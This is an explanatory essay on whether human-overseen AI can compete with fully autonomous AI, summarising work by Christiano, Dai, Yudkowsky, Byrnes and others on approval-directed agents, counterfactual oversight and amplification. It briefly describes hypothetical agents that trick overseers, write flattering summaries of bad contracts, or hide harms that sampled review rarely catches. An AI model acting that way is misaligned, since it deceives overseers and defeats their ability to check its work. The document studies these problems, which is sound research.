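# Whether AI systems under human oversight can compete with fully autonomous ones

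## What the claim says and what oversight means

Developers control AI systems largely by having people rate their behaviour during training, approve or refuse their actions during use, or watch them and step in when something goes wrong. An *overseen system* is an AI system whose training or actions depend on evaluation by people, or by AI systems that people direct. A *fully autonomous system* pursues its goal without needing anyone's evaluation or permission. Researchers in AI safety disagree about whether overseen systems could compete with fully autonomous ones in business, research and war, and eventually in settling space. If they could not, people might end up with a shrinking share of the world's resources even if oversight worked as its designers hoped.

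### The exchange between Wei Dai and Paul Christiano

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory and AI safety, briefly stated the pessimistic view in a comment thread on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), a post about how a reasoner should treat a tiny probability of an enormous payoff. One reader objected that even if Yudkowsky's answer was right, nobody yet had the arguments to justify building it into an AI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that people could build *act-based agents* without settling that question or others like it. An act-based agent serves its user's short-term preferences about its actions and has no long-term goal of its own, so its builders can postpone many philosophical questions.

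Dai granted that much, but he worried that act-based agents would have to compete with fully autonomous systems to colonise the universe, and that their reliance on people would probably give them "a significant weakness in at least one crucial area". The areas he listed were general speed, efficiency and creativity; conventional, cyber, psychological and biological warfare; cooperation and coordination; self-improvement; and space travel. Even if such agents were safe, he was not optimistic that the people behind them would win in the long run.

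Christiano's reply depends on how a system learns. Suppose the head buyer at a bicycle factory uses a purchasing agent, which is software that reads stock levels, asks suppliers for quotes, haggles and places orders.

The developers could build it by *imitation learning*, which means training a system to reproduce a demonstrator's actions. They would collect ten years of the head buyer's orders and letters, present the system with each situation she faced, and adjust it until its output matched what she did. Even if this worked perfectly, the system would do her job at machine speed but still overpay for saddles whenever she did, because nothing in the training pushes it towards better deals than hers.

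*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by trial and error. The purchasing agent tries something and receives a score, called a reward, and training makes the choices that preceded high scores more frequent. An *outcome reward* is based on the result of a whole task, such as what the parts cost and whether they arrived on time. A system trained this way may find a tactic that no human buyer has ever used.

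Christiano proposed an *approval-directed agent*, an act-based agent that takes the action it expects its overseer to rate highest. Developers can also train one with reinforcement learning, using the head buyer's rating as the reward instead of the final bill.

In reply to Dai, he cited his earlier piece on efficiency and said he saw no reason why an approval-directed agent would be at a serious disadvantage to a reinforcement learner, though he conceded that an imitation learner would be by default. He hoped that developers could generate the necessary feedback data in advance, so that a system already in use could run without access to people, but he called this only plausible. It might also be unnecessary, he said, if one could tolerate a "very modest (<1%) overhead from oversight".

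The 1% figure is a budget. Christiano did not derive it in the thread, and no experiment supports it. He also conceded that the arrangement would become a problem if it went on for long enough, though he expected a superintelligent civilisation to be able to deal with that at its leisure. Dai's side has no better evidence. Both are experienced, but their disagreement rests on hunches. Dai thought a weakness was likely, and Christiano did not see where a serious one would come from.

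### The argument in premises

Dai's comment compresses several claims, and a reader could accept some of them and reject others:

1. AI systems will compete for resources, and some of the competitors will be fully autonomous.
2. A significant weakness in one crucial area can lose that competition.
3. Overseen systems, because they depend on people, have a significant weakness in at least one crucial area.
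4. Therefore overseen systems, and the people they serve, will lose influence to fully autonomous systems in the long run.

Premise 1 is harder to escape than it looks, because Dai named two ways that autonomous competitors could arise. Somebody might build them on purpose, or an overseen system might drift into full autonomy because its owners took too little care. An agreement not to build autonomous systems, which Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) call for on grounds of risk in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would address only the first. If every developer complied and every owner stayed vigilant, overseen systems would have no autonomous rivals, but if even a few developers did not comply, their systems would be the rivals Dai described.

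The claim that one weakness can lose everything holds only if strength elsewhere cannot make up for it. A factory with a slow purchasing agent can compensate by holding more stock, but a country whose missile defences react too slowly may not be able to compensate with better universities. Christiano's later strategy-stealing assumption is that a group of people with the same resources as an unaligned AI can copy whatever strategy it uses to gain influence. This implies that such weaknesses need not be decisive.

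Premise 3 requires only that overseen systems fall behind in at least one area. If, for illustration, they had an 80% chance of keeping up in each of Dai's five areas, and the chances were independent, their chance of keeping up in all five would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. The chances are probably not independent, though, because a cheap and fast way of overseeing AI systems would help in most of the areas, and the lack of one would hurt in most of them. That correlation would raise the chance of keeping up in all five from 33% towards 80%.

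The argument depends largely on what counts as a "significant" weakness. If an overseen system runs 1% slower than its rival and that counts, premise 3 is true. But premise 2 then looks false, at least over any short period, because a 1% difference decides few contests. The argument works only if oversight weakens a system enough to make it lose, and whether it does may differ between buying saddles and fighting a war.

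### What a system can depend on people for

"Oversight" covers several kinds of dependence on people, which burden a system to very different degrees. The *training burden of oversight* is the extra expense, or lost ability, from having people evaluate a system's behaviour during training. The *runtime burden of oversight* is the time and opportunities lost when a working system must consult or wait for an overseer.

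A system can depend on human data. The purchasing agent may have learned from the head buyer's old orders, but it doesn't need to ask her anything once it is running, so this dependence puts it at no disadvantage at runtime. Any disadvantage comes from training, where her habits may limit its skill. Dependence on human data also doesn't distinguish overseen systems from fully autonomous ones, since an autonomous system may have learned from large amounts of human writing before its developers began training it on results.

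Human evaluation in training takes more work, because someone has to read and grade proposed orders. It can also make the agent worse, since a grader who misses the point of a clever order will train the agent not to place orders like it. Grading can continue after the agent is deployed without slowing it down. Under *counterfactual oversight*, people evaluate a sample of decisions at length for training, while the system acts immediately on all the others. The head buyer might spend Friday afternoon evaluating twenty of the week's orders while deliveries continue as usual.

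Permission before each action is where the waiting begins. Say the agent needs ten seconds to settle an order, the head buyer takes an hour on average to answer a request, and the agent stands idle in the meantime. Each order now takes 3,610 seconds, or 361 times as long. To stay within Christiano's 1%, the agent could refer only one order in 36,000 to her. If the overseer were another AI system that answered in one second, the agent could refer one order in ten at the same cost. (A sensible agent would get on with other orders while it waited, which softens the arithmetic for purchasing and does nothing for a decision that is worthless an hour late.)

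Some decisions must be made too quickly for an AI system to consult a human first. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of driverless vehicles, which must avoid accidents in a split second, and concludes that this sort of autonomy comes with less human oversight. That is true of oversight through permission but less clearly true of the other kinds, since engineers can still grade the car's driving in training and an authority can still decide which streets it may use.

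Monitoring with a power to interrupt barely slows the agent while all goes well. The head buyer watches outgoing orders on a screen and presses a button when one looks wrong, but this works only if she can keep up. She might manage to skim one order every ten seconds. At a thousand a second the button is useless, unless the agent slows down for her or other software monitors the orders.

People can also give authorisation in advance. The factory lets the agent spend up to 5,000 euros per order with any of forty approved suppliers without asking. But the agent may miss a good offer outside those limits, such as a half-price deal from an unapproved supplier that expires before anyone can authorise it. Advance authorisation also suits long distances. A probe at the nearest star would wait more than eight years for an answer from Earth, so people would have to build any oversight of its decisions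 into the probe before launch.

Finally, a living person's wishes may define the system's goal. An act-based purchasing agent aims to do what the head buyer would want it to do now, whereas a rival might have a fixed instruction to minimise the cost of parts. The agent doesn't need to pause, because it can act on its best guess about her wishes, but it does need up-to-date information about them. If she decides in March to stop buying from a supplier with a bad safety record, an agent that last heard from her in January is working towards the wrong goal. The rival doesn't have this problem because its instruction is fixed.

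Some of these arrangements are commonly named for the person's role. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each action. With a *human on the loop*, a person can watch and interrupt. With a *human out of the loop*, nobody does either. These terms describe how a system operates, not how it was trained, so a purchasing agent with no human in or on the loop may still have been trained on a million human ratings.

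The benefits of oversight can also outweigh the delay. If the head buyer stops an order for 10,000 wheels when the factory needed 1,000, she saves more than her hour was worth. Mitchell and colleagues list inaccuracy among the existing faults that autonomy makes worse, because the language models inside many agents produce errors that look correct, and these errors cascade when an agent works through many steps. The handicap in premise 3 is therefore the loss from delay minus the losses from mistakes that oversight prevents. With an unreliable agent, it may well be negative. It should grow as agents become reliable enough that the head buyer mostly approves what they would have done anyway.

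### Levels of autonomy

Researchers have proposed scales for the many designs between a tool that waits for every command and a system that answers to nobody. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The essay illustrates them with a single research request, keeping the agent's model, tools and surroundings the same and changing only the user's role. An operator plans the work while the agent suggests search queries. A collaborator divides the plan with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over the work. The agent does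 even more on its own when the user is an approver or an observer. In the factory, the head buyer would sign orders the agent had prepared if she were an approver, and would read the log if she were an observer.

The essay's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. This seems right for a finished system, and it helps the case for oversight because the supervised factory and its autonomous rival could then run the same model and differ only in runtime cost. But the claim doesn't cover training, the other half of the dispute. How people train a system affects what it can do, so a developer who requires human approval during training may end up with a different and possibly weaker model.

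In the essay, the "user" can also be an AI system, which matters for Dai's argument. A purchasing agent that waits for approval from a budgeting agent has low autonomy on this scale, but its speed doesn't depend on a person's reaction time. Whether people still oversee the pair depends on whether they direct the budgeting agent.

Mitchell and colleagues instead rank systems by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between branches, then picks tools and their settings, then decides whether to continue. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and executes new code beyond predefined constraints. They call systems that keep some human control semi-autonomous. This scale and the user-role scale can rank the same system differently. A purchasing agent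 that writes its own programs to compare quotes, but cannot spend money without a signature, ranks near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale and lower on the user-role scale. A simple reordering script that nobody has looked at in years ranks near the bottom of their scale and higher on the user-role scale. Dai's contrast is closer to the user-role scale, because he was concerned with dependence on people, and a system can operate without people even if it writes no code.

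### Effectiveness is a separate matter from safety

An overseen system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its overseers want. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice records the worry that an agent built to maximise approval would try to trick its overseer into approving. The purchasing agent might learn to write flattering summaries of bad contracts. The same notes record a worry that the best way to predict an overseer's ratings could involve goal-directed processes inside the agent, which might eventually overpower the approval-seeking layer around them. As IssaRice understands Christiano's replies, the overseer should be much smarter than the agent in training, and obviously catastrophic actions should look bad to that overseer. Christiano told Dai that approval-directed agents might be unsatisfying from a safety perspective.

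A fully autonomous system may be benign. Dai's preferred aim was an AI that could correct its own philosophical errors without human help, as people correct theirs, though he considered that a long shot too. If such an AI outcompeted every overseen system, premise 3 would be true, but people might still be well off.

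## Approval-directed agents and the case that oversight costs little

Christiano made his case that oversight needs few extra resources in *AI control on the cheap*, an essay on Arbital, a website of articles about mathematics and AI alignment. He was aiming for "modest additive overhead", meaning that the extra resources needed don't depend on how hard the problem is or how capable the system is. If alignment costs a million euros whatever the size of the project, it adds 10% to a project of ten million and 0.1% to a project of a billion. Christiano used approval-directed agents as a concrete example, but he thought the argument applied to aligned systems in general.

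### Hugh and Arthur

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano imagines an overseer, Hugh, and an approval-directed agent, Arthur. Arthur tries to predict how Hugh would rate each action if he considered it at length.

Christiano also named two other kinds of act-based agent on Arbital: an imitation learner, which takes the action its user would tell it to take, and a narrow value learner, which takes the action its user would prefer. At the bicycle factory, all three kinds of agent could handle the same order differently. The head buyer, asked on the spot, might say to buy from her usual saddle maker, and an imitation learner would do that. After an afternoon with the figures, she might rate a cheaper firm higher, and an approval-directed agent would choose that firm. A narrow value learner would infer from her past choices that she wants sound saddles by Friday at a low price,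 and order accordingly.

Christiano acknowledges that Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so its decisions can be no better than the weaker of the two allows. For example, Arthur won't play a winning chess sacrifice that Hugh would mistake for a blunder, while a program that simply tries to win would play it.

Christiano answers that Hugh can be a much better judge than he is a player. Arthur acts on a prediction of Hugh's rating, so Hugh doesn't have to produce most of the ratings. The imagined Hugh can therefore have hours to think, powerful computers, a staff of assistants and the benefit of hindsight. Instead of rating chess moves, he might also rate each small choice the program makes about which line of play to examine next. A program that makes billions of these choices, each of which Hugh would endorse after careful thought, might play far better than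 he does. An existing Arthur could also help Hugh oversee a more capable successor.

Christiano was "cautiously optimistic" but did not regard this as settled. He wrote that if an agent is smarter than its overseer expects, it won't be able to use all of its intelligence to make excellent plans. He called this a serious problem but said people could fix it by trial and error. One of his main concerns was whether approval-directed agents are generally as useful as goal-directed ones, or only when the overseer is extremely powerful.

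Arthur's choices also depend on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across despite the risk of disaster. To avoid this, Christiano proposes that ratings reflect how good or bad the outcomes are. If Hugh rated a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, driving across would still have an expected rating of 0.99, but Arthur would take the detour.

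### Acting first and asking later

In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano describes how counterfactual oversight would let the agent act without waiting for Hugh's verdict. Each time the system needs feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%. If the coin comes up heads, a person receives the relevant context and gives an opinion, possibly long after the decision. Otherwise, nobody reviews the decision. In both cases, the system immediately acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin came up heads.

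A system that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day, so with this coin its overseer would receive a little under one case a day and could spend the whole day on it. Christiano suggests that one person could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions carefully. He adds that a whole democracy could in principle serve as the overseer, because the answer can arrive late.

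He gives two reasons for not reducing the probability to zero. An overseer who steps in once a century may have forgotten what she is supposed to do, and the system needs some examples of her judgement to learn from. A few examples could be enough for a system that understands people well, but a weaker one would need many, which developers could share among similar systems.

Sampling decisions from live use also prevents a common failure of training. Developers usually train a system on a set of labeled examples and release it, and it then meets situations the examples didn't cover. With counterfactual oversight, decisions are selected for grading after the system has made them. Christiano argues in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that if the system can't predict which decisions people will grade, there can be no noticeable difference between those and the rest. The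 purchasing agent, for example, couldn't be careful only with the orders the head buyer will inspect.

Reviewing a sample of decisions works for common faults but much less well for rare ones. If an agent does something terrible once in a million decisions, and people review one decision in 100,000, they will catch it about once in 100 billion decisions. Christiano recognised that adversarial errors, rather than the amount of information an agent needs in order to learn, set the technical minimum for how often people must review decisions.

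The agent also has to predict people well. Christiano concedes that an agent that understands people poorly may make errors that a human overseer would have caught. He proposes a test in which researchers record the circumstances of a decision, have people deliberate about it at length, and check whether the AI or a person better predicts their conclusion. Where the AI does better, the case for keeping a person in the loop is much weaker.

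### When maximising approval loses nothing

Counterfactual oversight removes nearly all the runtime burden, but a fast agent that aims at the wrong thing would still lose. Christiano therefore compares the approval-directed agent with an ideal one that actually cares about what its users want. Let A(a) be the score that the overseer would give to action a, and let V(a) be the action's real value to her, with all its effects included. Christiano's condition is that

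E[A(a) | I] = E[V(a) | I]

for every action a and any information I that the agent might have, where E[ ] means the expected value. If this holds, an agent that ranks its options by expected approval gets exactly the same ranking as one that ranks them by expected value. Both always choose the same action, so training on A costs nothing in performance.

The overseer can meet the condition without being right about everything. Elsewhere Christiano gives the example of an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only needs to judge which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given what the AI knows and how long it has to think. She doesn't need to know where it is. Her evaluation has to take account of everything the AI can work out, but it doesn't have to go beyond that.

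That is still demanding. Suppose the purchasing agent has noticed, from thousands of delivery notes, that one firm's saddles crack in frost. If the head buyer would never find this out, her expected approval of an order from that firm is higher than the order's expected value, and the agent buys bad saddles. The agent would also turn down an unusual contract that would save a fortune if she wouldn't see the point of it. A rival agent that only minimized the final bill would sign it, so the factory would fall behind even though nothing unsafe had happened.

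To get close to equality, Christiano would give the overseer several AI assistants, each as capable as the agent under review. She might spend several hours on a decision that took the agent a minute, ask her assistants hundreds of questions, and inspect the agent's internal state. He thought it "quite plausible" that her verdict would then reflect everything the agent could figure out about value, but said this was certainly not obvious. He said he had to argue informally because nobody had a theory that would make these statements precise. Equal expectations trivially imply equal choices, but the claim that a real overseer could make the expectations equal is an intuition.

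### What the training costs

Expert time is expensive, so most of the cost of this scheme falls in training. Suppose a computer can instantly calculate a reward R, such as the money saved on an order. Christiano's simplest way to save expert time is to give the agent R in every trial. In a randomly chosen fraction ε of trials, the overseer also supplies her approval score A, and the agent receives an additional reward of (A − R)/ε.

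For a given action, the average total reward is

R + ε × (A − R)/ε = R + (A − R) = A.

On average, then, the agent is training on approval, even though people have evaluated almost none of what it did. The disadvantage is noise. The additional reward equals (A − R)/ε with probability ε and zero otherwise, so the average of its square is (A − R)²/ε. Subtracting the square of its average gives the variance:

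(A − R)²/ε − (A − R)² = (A − R)²(1 − ε)/ε.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, an evaluation takes as many resources as 100 ordinary trials, and someone evaluates each trial with probability ε = 0.0001. Evaluations then add an average overhead of 0.0001 × 100 = 1%. If A and R differ by 0.01, the agent receives a correction of 100 in the rare trial that someone evaluates, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1, as wide as the whole reward scale. If they differ by 0.1, the correction is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 10.

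Training can average out noise if there are enough trials. To estimate the average reward to within about 0.01, the agent would need around 10,000 trials in the first case, with 1 evaluation among them on average, and a million in the second, with 100. The number of evaluations is roughly the square of the gap divided by the square of the precision, and for small ε it doesn't depend on ε. This fits Christiano's hope for an additive overhead, because a longer training run would not need more human attention to reach the same precision.

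But the calculation covers only one kind of decision with a constant gap between R and A, while a real agent makes many kinds with different gaps. Christiano expects the amount of human feedback needed to depend on how much people's preferences complicate the underlying task. The purchasing agent could learn to forecast demand and haggle from millions of trials without the head buyer. It would need her feedback only to learn preferences such as her refusal to deal with firms that mistreat their workers.

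Christiano also suggests training a second model, A′, to predict approval from all the available information, including R. The agent would receive A′ in every trial, plus a correction of (A − A′)/ε in the evaluated ones. He says ε could then be roughly as small as the predictor's root-mean-square error, so a predictor with an error of 0.01 would require evaluating 1% of trials. If each evaluation costs as much as 100 trials, the cost of training doubles. Keeping the overhead to 1% would require an error of 0.0001, unless evaluations were cheaper or the developers accepted more noise.

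Choosing the most informative cases, or asking the overseer questions that reveal her preferences faster than grading does, could reduce the number of evaluations further. Christiano's intuition was that ε could be very small whenever the difference between A and R is easy to learn, but he admitted that he had no idea how to express this rigorously. The mean and variance of the estimator are proven, but the number of evaluations that a highly capable agent would need is still a guess. The estimator also corrects only the difference between R and A, so if the overseer approves of the wrong things, the agent will be trained to do them.

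In Arbital's copy of the essay, Christiano suspected that society could cope if aligned AI were "10% more expensive or maybe even twice as expensive", because it has enough ability to coordinate and enough safeguards. He still preferred to aim for no overhead, since he thought many designs with apparently minor inefficiencies would prove completely impractical. In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, he called even a tenfold slowdown almost totally doomed, while Yudkowsky could accept something like twentyfold.

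Low training costs don't guarantee that the resulting agent will perform well. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, separates training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. The estimator helps with training competitiveness, but performance competitiveness depends on the overseer's judgement, so Christiano needed a way to keep that judgement ahead of the agent's.

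### Keeping the overseer ahead of the agent

*Iterated distillation and amplification* is Christiano's plan for doing this. *Amplification* means giving a person AI helpers so the group can do more than the person alone. *Distillation* means training a single fast model to do what the group does.

At the factory, the developers might begin with a model, A₀, that does the head buyer's work about as well as she does. It would have no new skills, but it would be faster than she is, and she could run many copies at once. Faced with a difficult contract, she asks one copy to check the supplier's accounts, another to compare freight charges and a third to look for legal problems. She then combines their answers. This group is slow and expensive, but it should make better decisions than either she or A₀ could make alone. The developers use it to train a new model, A₁, which learns either to produce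 the group's answers directly or to take the actions that the group rates highest. In the next round the head buyer works with copies of A₁, and the group trains A₂. With H for the human overseer, each round is

Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₙ)).

Whoever evaluates a new model therefore has many copies of the previous model to help. The hope is that together they always know at least as much as the model they are training.

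AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, improved in a similar way. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search procedure looked ahead to find better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, which made the next search stronger. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano argued that something comparable might work for alignment. If a system is close enough to aligned at the start, letting it think longer might make it both smarter and more aligned.

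This is also why a slow aligned system could be enough to produce a fast one. Christiano suggested that if developers could build an aligned system only 10% as efficient as its unaligned counterpart, they could use it as the overseer for an efficient one. Suppose the slow system needs ten times as much computing to judge a decision as the fast one needs to make it. Having it judge one decision in a thousand would add 1% to the computing required. Users would run only the fast system, and the developers would keep the slow one.

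This approach works only if distillation doesn't damage the model's alignment and amplification doesn't produce harmful plans that no member of the group intended. At least some people must also be able to keep improving their decisions by delegating, without reaching a limit. Nobody has proved that these conditions hold, and even Christiano's side considered the cost of the repeated training an open question.

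### Yudkowsky's challenges to amplification

Yudkowsky doubted that a large group of aligned helpers would itself be aligned. He compared it to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces sensible replies in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating the symbols. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside can't use that understanding to order the meal he wants. Similarly, if each helper handles a fragment of a problem and none sees the whole, their good intentions may have little influence on the result.

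Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole, but he thought misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents that were free of such pressures, combine them in ways that didn't introduce any, and repeat.

Another of Yudkowsky's challenges matters more for competition. He imagined helpers who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and stop work at the end of that day. He asked how a succession of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that requires a real understanding of calculus. They could carry out the steps of a more intelligent program without understanding it, but then the intelligence would be in the program, along with whatever goals it had. Christiano replied that they disagreed about how far people can divide intellectual work into pieces, and hoped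 to settle this by testing simple tasks on which their intuitions differed. If Christiano is wrong, an amplified overseer will be weakest at research that can't be divided, and a rival trained on results wouldn't need to divide it.

Yudkowsky also thought the comparison with AlphaGo Zero was too generous, because the rules of Go determine who has won. A system that learns only from its own longer deliberations has no such outside check and may stop improving. Christiano conceded that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He did not consider this a strong objection because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

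The challenge most relevant to how much oversight slows development concerns side effects. A developer who wants a program that solves Rubik's Cubes can run it and reward the AI that wrote it if it works. There is no such simple test for a developer who also wants to be sure that the program doesn't secretly send mobile phone signals. That developer has to solve new problems before starting training, while a less careful one can start at once. Yudkowsky found it extremely plausible that difficulties of this sort would add up to two extra years of development.

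Christiano proposed using a smarter overseer with some insight into the agent's reasoning, and methods for finding situations where the agent was likely to behave badly. He regarded both as hard problems. He said that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

### When the agent knows something the overseer doesn't

Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why a smarter overseer does not necessarily know everything a weaker agent knows. The agent proposes an action, and the overseer rewards it according to her estimate of the action's value. The agent has the right incentive only if her estimate makes efficient use of what the agent knows, which is difficult to arrange even when she is smarter than the agent. For example, an agent can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in an instant, but no known method would let an overseer with conventional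 computers recover the primes from the product. An agent that built something harmful into a design could have the same advantage over whoever inspected the design.

One attempted solution, described in *informed oversight* on the forum LessWrong, is to show the overseer the agent's thought processes as well as its action, so that she could use everything the agent used. But she would have to understand something about how the agent's mind works, and a method that assumed less about this would be better. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the same goal on the podcast AXRP (2021) as extracting everything a model knows, or creating an overseer who knows all of it. Barnes presented debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge, as an efficient way to achieve this, closely related to iterated distillation and amplification.

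If the gap remains, the overseer can approve only of actions whose merits she understands, but then the agent gives up every good idea she can't follow. Or she can approve of an action because similar ones have worked before. People reason this way all the time, and an overseer who refused to would be at a serious disadvantage. But this rewards the agent for results she can't explain, and an action with a hidden harm may have a good record until the harm appears.

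### Dai's doubt that alignment comes free

Dai accepted that efficient aligned systems almost certainly exist among all possible designs, but he doubted that people would find them as cheaply as unaligned ones. He argued that a system aligned with complex human values would be more complex, and therefore more expensive to design, program, maintain and secure. An AI with a human controller at its core has more points to attack than one whose only goal is to make paperclips. Its developers would also risk losing the alignment whenever they improved the design.

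Christiano replied that the AI doesn't need a complete account of human values. It could protect a group of people, gather resources and give them control once they had worked out what they wanted. The AI would need to understand what it means for those people to be secure and in control, which he thought was a much more modest requirement. Dai answered that the people would still be hard to protect. An AI can copy itself, compare the copies, spread out across space and move to tougher hardware, but the people it protects can do none of this. Christiano thought this difference would matter only until people could run as software, and he didn't expect significant losses in the meantime.

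This doesn't fully answer Dai's point about redesign. Christiano's overhead is a fixed addition for a given agent, but developers may replace their agents every few months. If they have to gather much of the hard-to-collect feedback again each time, overseen systems incur that overhead repeatedly. The total could still be small if enough of the old feedback carried over to the new design, but neither Christiano nor Dai had an estimate of how much would.

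### Approval without amplification

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might be made safe, thinks that iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) would never produce very powerful AI, but he wants to keep the approval-directed agent. *Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) begins with the worry that an agent maximising its eventual rating would trick or brainwash the person who gives it. An approval-directed agent is instead supposed to judge its plans by that person's present views, and that person would strongly disapprove of a plan to brainwash them.

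Byrnes, following the researcher Abram Demski, sees two difficulties. The AI would have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, so it would need a learned substitute for Hugh, and the substitute's evaluations might differ from Hugh's. The substitute would also be limited by what Hugh knows. If an AI is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considers an idea that depends on concepts Hugh doesn't understand, it can't use an accurate imitation of Hugh to judge whether the idea is worth trying.

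Byrnes looks to human pride for a way forward. He describes Alex, who greatly admires Hugh, a man who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but he wouldn't trick Hugh into thinking him honest, even if he were sure of getting away with it. The trick would later impress the real Hugh, but when Alex considers it, he imagines Hugh being appalled, so he drops the plan. Byrnes attributes this to an innate drive he calls "Approval Reward", and thinks something like it may be possible in brain-like AI.

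The analogy bears on the capability problem because the person whose approval matters doesn't have to understand the work. In the discussion below his post, Byrnes notes that admiration for a cartoon character might influence a physicist's conduct, though the character could never have evaluated string theory. If approval governs only qualities such as honesty and loyalty, the overseer's ignorance of physics might not hold the agent back. But someone still has to make sure that the imagined overseer has good judgement. A commenter objected that if imagined approval drifts away from what is good, no feedback corrects it, whereas Christiano's overseer at least evaluates some real decisions. Byrnes says that he has no plan for aligning such an AI and doesn't yet know whether the analogy leads to one.

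## Learning by imitation compared with learning by reinforcement

An imitation learner is at a disadvantage by default, as Christiano conceded, partly because its demonstrator's skill limits its own. Its small mistakes can also lead it into situations the demonstrator never faced. Researchers have found ways to contain these mistakes, but the demonstrator's skill remains a limit unless the system also learns from something else.

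### How small errors compound

Suppose the purchasing agent copies the head buyer correctly 99.9% of the time in situations like those in her records. One day it fails to reorder spokes, and the factory runs out. The head buyer never let that happen, so her records don't show what to do next. The agent guesses, perhaps by placing its usual order for rims, and the factory's situation becomes even less like anything in the records.

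Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on this damage that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let a task have T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let ε be the imitator's average error rate in the situations that the demonstrator meets. If J(π) is the imitator's expected total cost and J(π*) is the demonstrator's, then

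J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The chance that the imitator leaves the demonstrator's path is at most Tε. Once it has left, it may incur the maximum loss at every remaining step, for a total of up to T. Multiplying the two gives a bound of T²ε on its expected extra loss. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the imitator has up to a 10% chance of leaving the path and can lose up to 100 if it does, so the bound is 10. On some problems, an imitator's extra loss does grow with the square of the number of steps.

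The bound is much lower if the demonstrator corrects the learner in the situations the learner itself gets into. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over right after it. A learner with an error rate of ε in its own situations has an extra cost of at most uTε. If u is 1, the same figures give 0.1 instead of 10. But u is small only where mistakes are recoverable. If one wrong order could ruin the factory for the rest of the task, u would be as large as T and the bound would be 10 again.

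Ross and colleagues turned this into a training method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. At the factory, the agent would draft a week's orders, the head buyer would write down what she would have done in each situation, and the developers would add her answers to the data and retrain. They would repeat this until the data showed the agent how she would respond to the situations its own mistakes typically create. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in a kart-racing game, where a human demonstrated, and on Super Mario Bros., where a near-optimal planning program did. It outperformed earlier methods on both. It also takes more of the demonstrator's time than handing over ten years of old orders would, so in this case more human involvement in training makes the system more capable.

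### When the gap closes

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the demonstrator during training.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reached a more favourable result by adding assumptions. Their imitator learns only from recorded demonstrations, and its training penalises it according to how little probability it gave to the action the demonstrator actually took. They assume that the learner is able to represent the demonstrator's rule for choosing actions, that the same rule applies at every step, and that the total payoff of a task lies between 0 and R. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the imitator's expected shortfall is at most roughly

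R × log|Π| / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of rules the learner could have chosen. The length of the task doesn't appear.

One way to see why is to treat each demonstration as a test of a whole rule. If a candidate rule would depart from the head buyer's behaviour somewhere in one task out of ten, it has a 90% chance of agreeing with her throughout one demonstration, but only about a 0.003% chance of agreeing throughout 100. These chances are the same whether each task has ten steps or a thousand.

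If the possible payoff grows with the number of steps, so that R equals T, the bound grows linearly. The growth becomes quadratic when the demonstrator can follow an unrelated rule at each step. It can also become quadratic when the demonstrator acts partly at random, although Foster and colleagues show that it stays linear in that case if mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense above.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by using reinforcement learning to train expert programs for a simulated walking robot and for the Atari game BeamRider. They then trained imitators on the experts' recorded runs and varied the length of the task, rescaling payoffs so that length alone couldn't change them. As the task got longer, the gap between imitators and experts stayed about the same for the robot and shrank slightly for the game. Simplified experiments on generating text gave broadly similar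 but less tidy results. The researchers still expect imitators to be unstable in practice, for reasons the current theory is too coarse to capture.

So good data and a suitable training method can often control the risk of compounding errors. But both bounds compare an imitator with its demonstrator, who may be bad at the task, so a perfect copy of the head buyer would still overpay for saddles.

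### AlphaGo Zero and human games

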